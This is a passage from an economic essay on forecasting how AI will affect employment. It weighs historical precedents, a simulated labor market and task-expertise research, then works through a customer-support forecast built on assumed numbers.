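Bayraktar counts four matches, one mixed case and no misses, but describes the older rows as a check on the direction of the effect, not as estimates. That caveat could be stronger, because none of the five rows could have missed. The inputs for the first three came from the known outcomes, and the AI row is checked against the model's own result. The robot row uses real estimates, in which one more robot per thousand workers cuts wages by 0.42% and reduces employment. Its score had to be negative because both effects are negative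 and the row omits spending by owners.

The result for AI is also fragile. If workers in general gained 0.86 cents instead of 0.5, the score would be zero, and Bayraktar's range runs from a loss of 1.9 cents to a gain of 1.6. The score measures spending and pay, not the number of jobs, so it couldn't have tested the cost-structure hypothesis anyway.

Park describes a stricter test, retroactive forecasting, which uses only the information that people had before the outcome. For cotton in 1800, that would include the price of yarn, weavers' pay and the cost of a mill, but not what happened to the weavers. Ideally, someone who didn't know the history would sort the cases.

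### A simulation without a threshold

*Displacement Is Endogenous* uses a simulated market instead of history to test a mechanism. In the simulation, 300 people look for work at 25 firms that start with eight positions each. AI workers cost 70% of the human wage and apply to five firms at a time, while people find openings slowly. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points at a demand elasticity of 1.5, by 4.1 points at 2, and by 0.7 points at 4.

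In Bessen's model, cheaper production adds jobs when elasticity is above 1, so all of these runs should have gained some. They didn't, because AI also applies for the new positions in the simulation, whereas every extra yard of cloth in Bessen's mills needs a worker. If AI fills a third of all jobs, the total number of jobs has to grow by half to keep the same number of people employed. At an elasticity of 2, firms expanded from 250 positions to 312, but 12 fewer people had work.

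Wages in the simulation are fixed, so workers can't regain jobs by accepting lower pay. The formula for firms' revenue requires an elasticity above 1, so the simulation can't show whether the results change when elasticity crosses 1.

Surprisingly, unemployment rises by 9.2 points when AI costs as much as a person, more than twice the increase when AI costs 30% less. At the higher cost, firms have no reason to expand, but they still fill many openings with AI. This result depends on the assumption that firms have an unlimited supply of AI applicants that never miss an opening. A real firm that saved nothing by using AI might not bother with it. The paper warns that its numbers don't describe real markets, but the mechanism is useful to a forecaster, who needs to know both how much additional work customers would buy and whether people or AI would do it.

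### Which tasks the machine takes

The best-tested alternative to sorting precedents by cost structure is sorting them by how much skill the automated tasks needed. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) begins with accounting clerks and inventory clerks, two occupations that both lost routine tasks to computers but had opposite outcomes.

| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Real hourly pay in 1980 | Real hourly pay in 2018 |
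|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Computers took over accounting clerks' simpler work, such as basic bookkeeping, and left them with problems that needed training. Fewer people could do the job, and those who could earned more. Inventory clerks' routine work had been the skilled part of their job. Once computers did it, the remaining work was largely counting and stocking, which many more people could do and which paid less.

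Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 American occupations. They compared descriptions of each occupation's tasks in 1977 and 2018 and measured skill by how rare and specialized the words were. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) applies the idea to AI, which could make some elite jobs harder to enter and others easier. Separately, occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink, whatever skill the tasks needed. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) give the example of an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks. Productivity rises whichever tasks go, but losing expert tasks should raise employment and may lower pay, while losing inexpert tasks should raise pay.

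This explains some outcomes that cost structure can't. Experienced developers have kept their jobs while younger ones struggle to get hired, although both groups write first copies. Translation agencies that pay for post-editing can hire less experienced people, which helps explain why post-editing rates are lower. Film projectionists took a pay cut when sound on film made their work routine.

However, Autor and Thompson assume that people must still do the remaining tasks. Sound film left theater musicians with no tasks, so there was no remaining work whose skill level could matter. Autor and Thompson also assume that the elasticity of demand for an occupation's work is above 1, and they concede that saturated demand could explain the falling number of accounting clerks. The power loom is also a difficult case for the theory. It made weaving easier to learn, which should have brought in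 more weavers, but it cut the labor per yard so sharply that factories never employed as many weavers as had once worked by hand.

A forecaster can use cost structure to help predict whether growing sales will need more people, and expertise to help predict who those people will be and what they will earn.

### New work, bargaining power and speed

New tasks also offset automation. According to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, which summarizes research by Autor and three co-authors, people in new kinds of work earn a premium because few others have the necessary skills yet. Building factories during the Second World War seems to have moved local workers into better-paid jobs. This is good evidence that new work matters for the whole economy, but it is hard to use in a forecast for one occupation, because nobody can list the new tasks in advance and the people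 who get them may come from elsewhere.

Bargaining power affects who keeps the savings, but bargaining power itself depends partly on cost structure. That is why the musicians' union could win royalties from record companies but couldn't stop sound film. Workers can still lack bargaining power when every unit requires their labor, as hand weavers did.

The harm to existing workers also depends on how quickly jobs disappear compared with the length of a working life. Suppose people work for 45 years and an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age. About 2.2% then retire each year, so an occupation that hires nobody can shrink by 22% in ten years without dismissing anyone. The two-year collapse in theater music was about ten times faster than this. The number of American interpreters and translators fell by 5.6% between 2023 and 2025, only slightly more than retirements would explain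 under these assumptions, although freelancers can lose much of their income and still be counted.

Workers usually had that time with past technologies. In Forked Lightning, Deming cites research on 166 countries, which took about 45 years on average to adopt a new technology after its invention. Forty years after Edison opened his first power plant, electricity drove only a little over half of the machinery in American factories. Adoption has become faster since then, and people have taken up generative AI faster than they did personal computers or the internet.

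### A procedure for choosing

These results suggest a procedure for forecasting employment in one occupation. Most of the steps concern the occupation, and the precedents come last so that the forecaster has less room to choose the one they prefer.

1. Split the occupation into tasks and estimate the share of working time each one takes.
2. For each task, decide whether its labor is part of the marginal cost or the fixed cost, both now and after AI takes over what it can.
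3. Estimate the price elasticity of demand at today's price, not at the price when the industry was young.
4. Ask whether the best provider could serve the whole market. If so, expect work and income to concentrate.
5. Ask how many buyers want a person, and whether they would still want one at several times the price.
6. Choose several precedents that match the answers, give each a weight, and report a range.

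A well-known failed forecast about AI and jobs skipped some of these steps. In 2016, AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*. AI did spread through medical imaging, and the American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 products that regulators have cleared. But radiologists also check findings against a patient's history, decide what is urgent and take responsibility for the report, and an aging population needs more scans. The first and third steps would have identified both the radiologists' other work and the growing demand for scans.

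However, that is easy to say in hindsight, and Bayraktar's back-test has the same weakness. A better test is to apply the procedure to an occupation whose future is still unknown.

### Customer support as an example

All the numbers in this example are assumptions. The forecast covers the next five years and starts with 100 people who answer customers' questions for various companies. Of these, 50 handle routine questions, such as where a parcel is, 30 handle harder problems, such as a disputed bill, and 20 handle sensitive cases, such as closing the account of someone who has died.

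Nearly all of this labor is part of the marginal cost, because each question takes someone's time. When AI answers a question alone, that question takes no labor. A few people still maintain the AI system and the information it uses, but their number hardly depends on how many questions arrive.

Suppose a customer support question now costs $10 to answer, including $7.50 for labor, and AI adds $0.50. Customers rarely pay for support directly, so the relevant elasticity is how much companies expand support as it gets cheaper, for example through shorter queues or longer hours.

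| | Mild case | Middle case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work left to people | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Harder work left to people | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Sensitive work left to people | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| Price elasticity of demand | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| New jobs maintaining the system | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| **Jobs after five years, per 100 today** | **93** | **68** | **42** |

In the middle case, today's questions would take 54 people instead of 100. The cost of a question would fall from $10 to $7.05, and at an elasticity of 0.5 companies would answer 19% more questions. That would take 64 people, and the four maintenance jobs would bring the total to 68. Keeping all 100 jobs would require an elasticity of about 1.65. These figures assume that the additional questions have the same mix as today's. If they are mostly routine, because people now ask things they would once have looked up,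 the extra demand would add fewer jobs.

These figures also cover the fourth and fifth steps. One AI system could serve many companies, so the severe case leaves little routine work. No human agent could serve the whole market, so no agent becomes a star. The share of work left to people covers both customers who insist on a person and questions that AI gets wrong.

The mild case roughly resembles translation before 2023, when machines handled a huge number of words and the number of translators still grew. The middle case roughly resembles post-editing, and the severe one roughly resembles what mechanical exchanges did to local telephone operators. Giving the middle case half the weight and the others a quarter each yields an average of 68 jobs. Weights of 60% on the mild case, 30% on the middle one and 10% on the severe one yield 80, and reversing those weights yields 55. Comparing these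 averages shows how much of a disagreement comes from the choice of precedent, though it doesn't settle which precedent applies.

The forecast is therefore a loss of between 7 and 58 jobs in every 100, with a central estimate of about 32. This range is wide, but it is useful for finding out what to measure. In the middle case, changing only the share of routine work left to people leaves between 59 and 80 jobs, and changing only the elasticity of demand leaves between 62 and 81. Demand therefore matters about as much as AI's ability, although public debate concentrates on ability. A company could measure how demand responds by shortening the queue for some of its customers and counting how many more questions they ask.

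Pay would depend partly on how much expertise the remaining work requires. If AI takes the routine questions, the agents who stay need more skill, and Autor and Thompson's results suggest that their pay would rise. If AI also tells them how to settle the harder cases, more people could do the job and pay could fall. A drop from 100 jobs to 68 in five years is about 7% a year. If a quarter of agents leave each year anyway, companies could make that cut without dismissing anyone. The losses would fall on people who never got hired, as the Canaries study suggests for young developers.

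### Forecasts and labor data in 2026

Expert forecasts for the whole economy are much milder than the central estimate for customer support. Half of the economists in the Wall Street Journal's survey expected no net change in jobs. The two views are compatible because support employs a small share of the workforce. If it employs 2.5 million people in a workforce of 170 million, which are also round assumptions, losing 32% of those jobs would put 800,000 people out of work. That is less than half a percent of the workforce, even if none of them found another job.

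Amodei's forecast of 10 to 20% unemployment goes much further. Every five points of unemployment is 8.5 million people, which would take more than ten losses the size of the one in customer support, again assuming that nobody who lost a job found another. That could happen only if AI did most of the work in many occupations at about the same time and left few others for people to move to. None of the five precedents provides a base rate for job losses that broad.

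National data from early 2026 cannot settle the choice of reference class. Bayraktar reports that 18% of American firms, which employ about a third of workers, used AI in the months around the turn of the year. Output per hour was 2.9% higher in the first quarter than a year earlier, but real hourly pay fell by 0.5% during the quarter, and workers received 54.1% of income. These figures could be an early sign that the gains from AI are going mainly to owners, but quarterly pay also fluctuates for many other reasons. An occupation such as customer support could lose a third of its jobs without clearly changing any of these figures.

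In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years, and he was wrong about the technology. Hinton was largely right about the technology but wrong about the jobs. We can tell that both forecasts were wrong because they gave dates. Amodei's forecast also has a date and a number, unlike Elon Musk's that "probably none of us will have a job".
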